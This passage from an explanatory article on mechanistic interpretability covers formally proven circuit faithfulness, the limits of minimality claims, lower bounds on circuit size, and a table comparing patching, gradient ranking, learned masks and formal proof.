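The proofs added only a few components to each circuit. Most circuits from the ordinary search failed somewhere close to the images used to find them. Proving the second guarantee took even longer for three of the four models. For everyday objects, proving it took 5,409 seconds, and the circuits kept an average of 66 of the 72 filters.

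However, each circuit's guarantee covers only three images and small changes to them. For handwritten digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When the researchers raised this limit to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. On digits and everyday objects, the guarantee also allowed the circuit's logit for the correct class to differ from the network's by up to 2, which may be enough to change the predicted class. The researchers also tested a stricter condition that keeps the correct class ahead of its closest competitor.

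A circuit that has been proven faithful may still be larger than necessary. In the XOR network, removing any one component from the circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ makes it unfaithful, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is faithful on its own. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop at a circuit that contains a smaller faithful one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that the search avoids this error if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores do not have this property, since adding a Negative Name Mover can lower the logit difference.

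To support its guarantees, the paper gives conditions under which the property holds. One is that the network must be able to produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. Taken literally, this is impossible in almost any network with several layers, because the activations in one layer determine those in the next. The proofs of faithfulness do not need this condition, so they are more secure than the claims about minimality.

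The same property would also make it possible to find the smallest circuit. If removing a group of components from the full network breaks the behaviour, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that group. The smallest set with a member from every such group gives a lower limit on circuit size, and if that set is itself faithful, it is the smallest circuit. The researchers tested the 4,991 groups of up to three neurons in the digit network, and some circuits from the greedy search matched the lower limit. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small would form 497,784 groups of up to three, which could each require a separate proof.

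### What each method guarantees

The next table compares the main methods. The last column gives examples of the largest models researchers have used them on, not theoretical limits.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | The effect of each tested patch on each tested prompt, up to rounding | The chosen prompts, replacement values and metric suit the question | Every head in Llama-3.1-8B, and a sample of neurons in Qwen3-32B |
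| Gradient ranking | Nothing in general | The metric is close to linear over the patch, or the errors rarely change the ranking | All neurons in the tested layers of Qwen3-32B |
| Learned masks | Nothing before testing, then the measured faithfulness of the final circuit on the test prompts | Training finds a good mask, and rounding it does little damage | 3.87 million edges in CodeLlama-13B |
| Formal proof | A limit on the circuit's error for every input or replacement value in a range | The range and tolerance suit the question, and the program finishes the proof | 8 to 72 components in small image models |

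None of these methods guarantees a unique explanation. The small circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues found in CodeLlama-13B, for example, does not rule out a smaller one or a different one of the same size. Formal proof covers infinitely many inputs, but current verification programs have difficulty with transformers.

A researcher can get a stronger result in a large model by studying only a few components. Adolfi and colleagues show that checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any subset of a chosen set of components is manageable if the set is small, even when the network is large. For example, the three Name Movers and eight Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit have 2,048 subsets. Testing all of them on one prompt, with one choice of replacement values, would reveal every interaction among these 11 heads under those conditions, but no interactions with the model's other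 133 heads.
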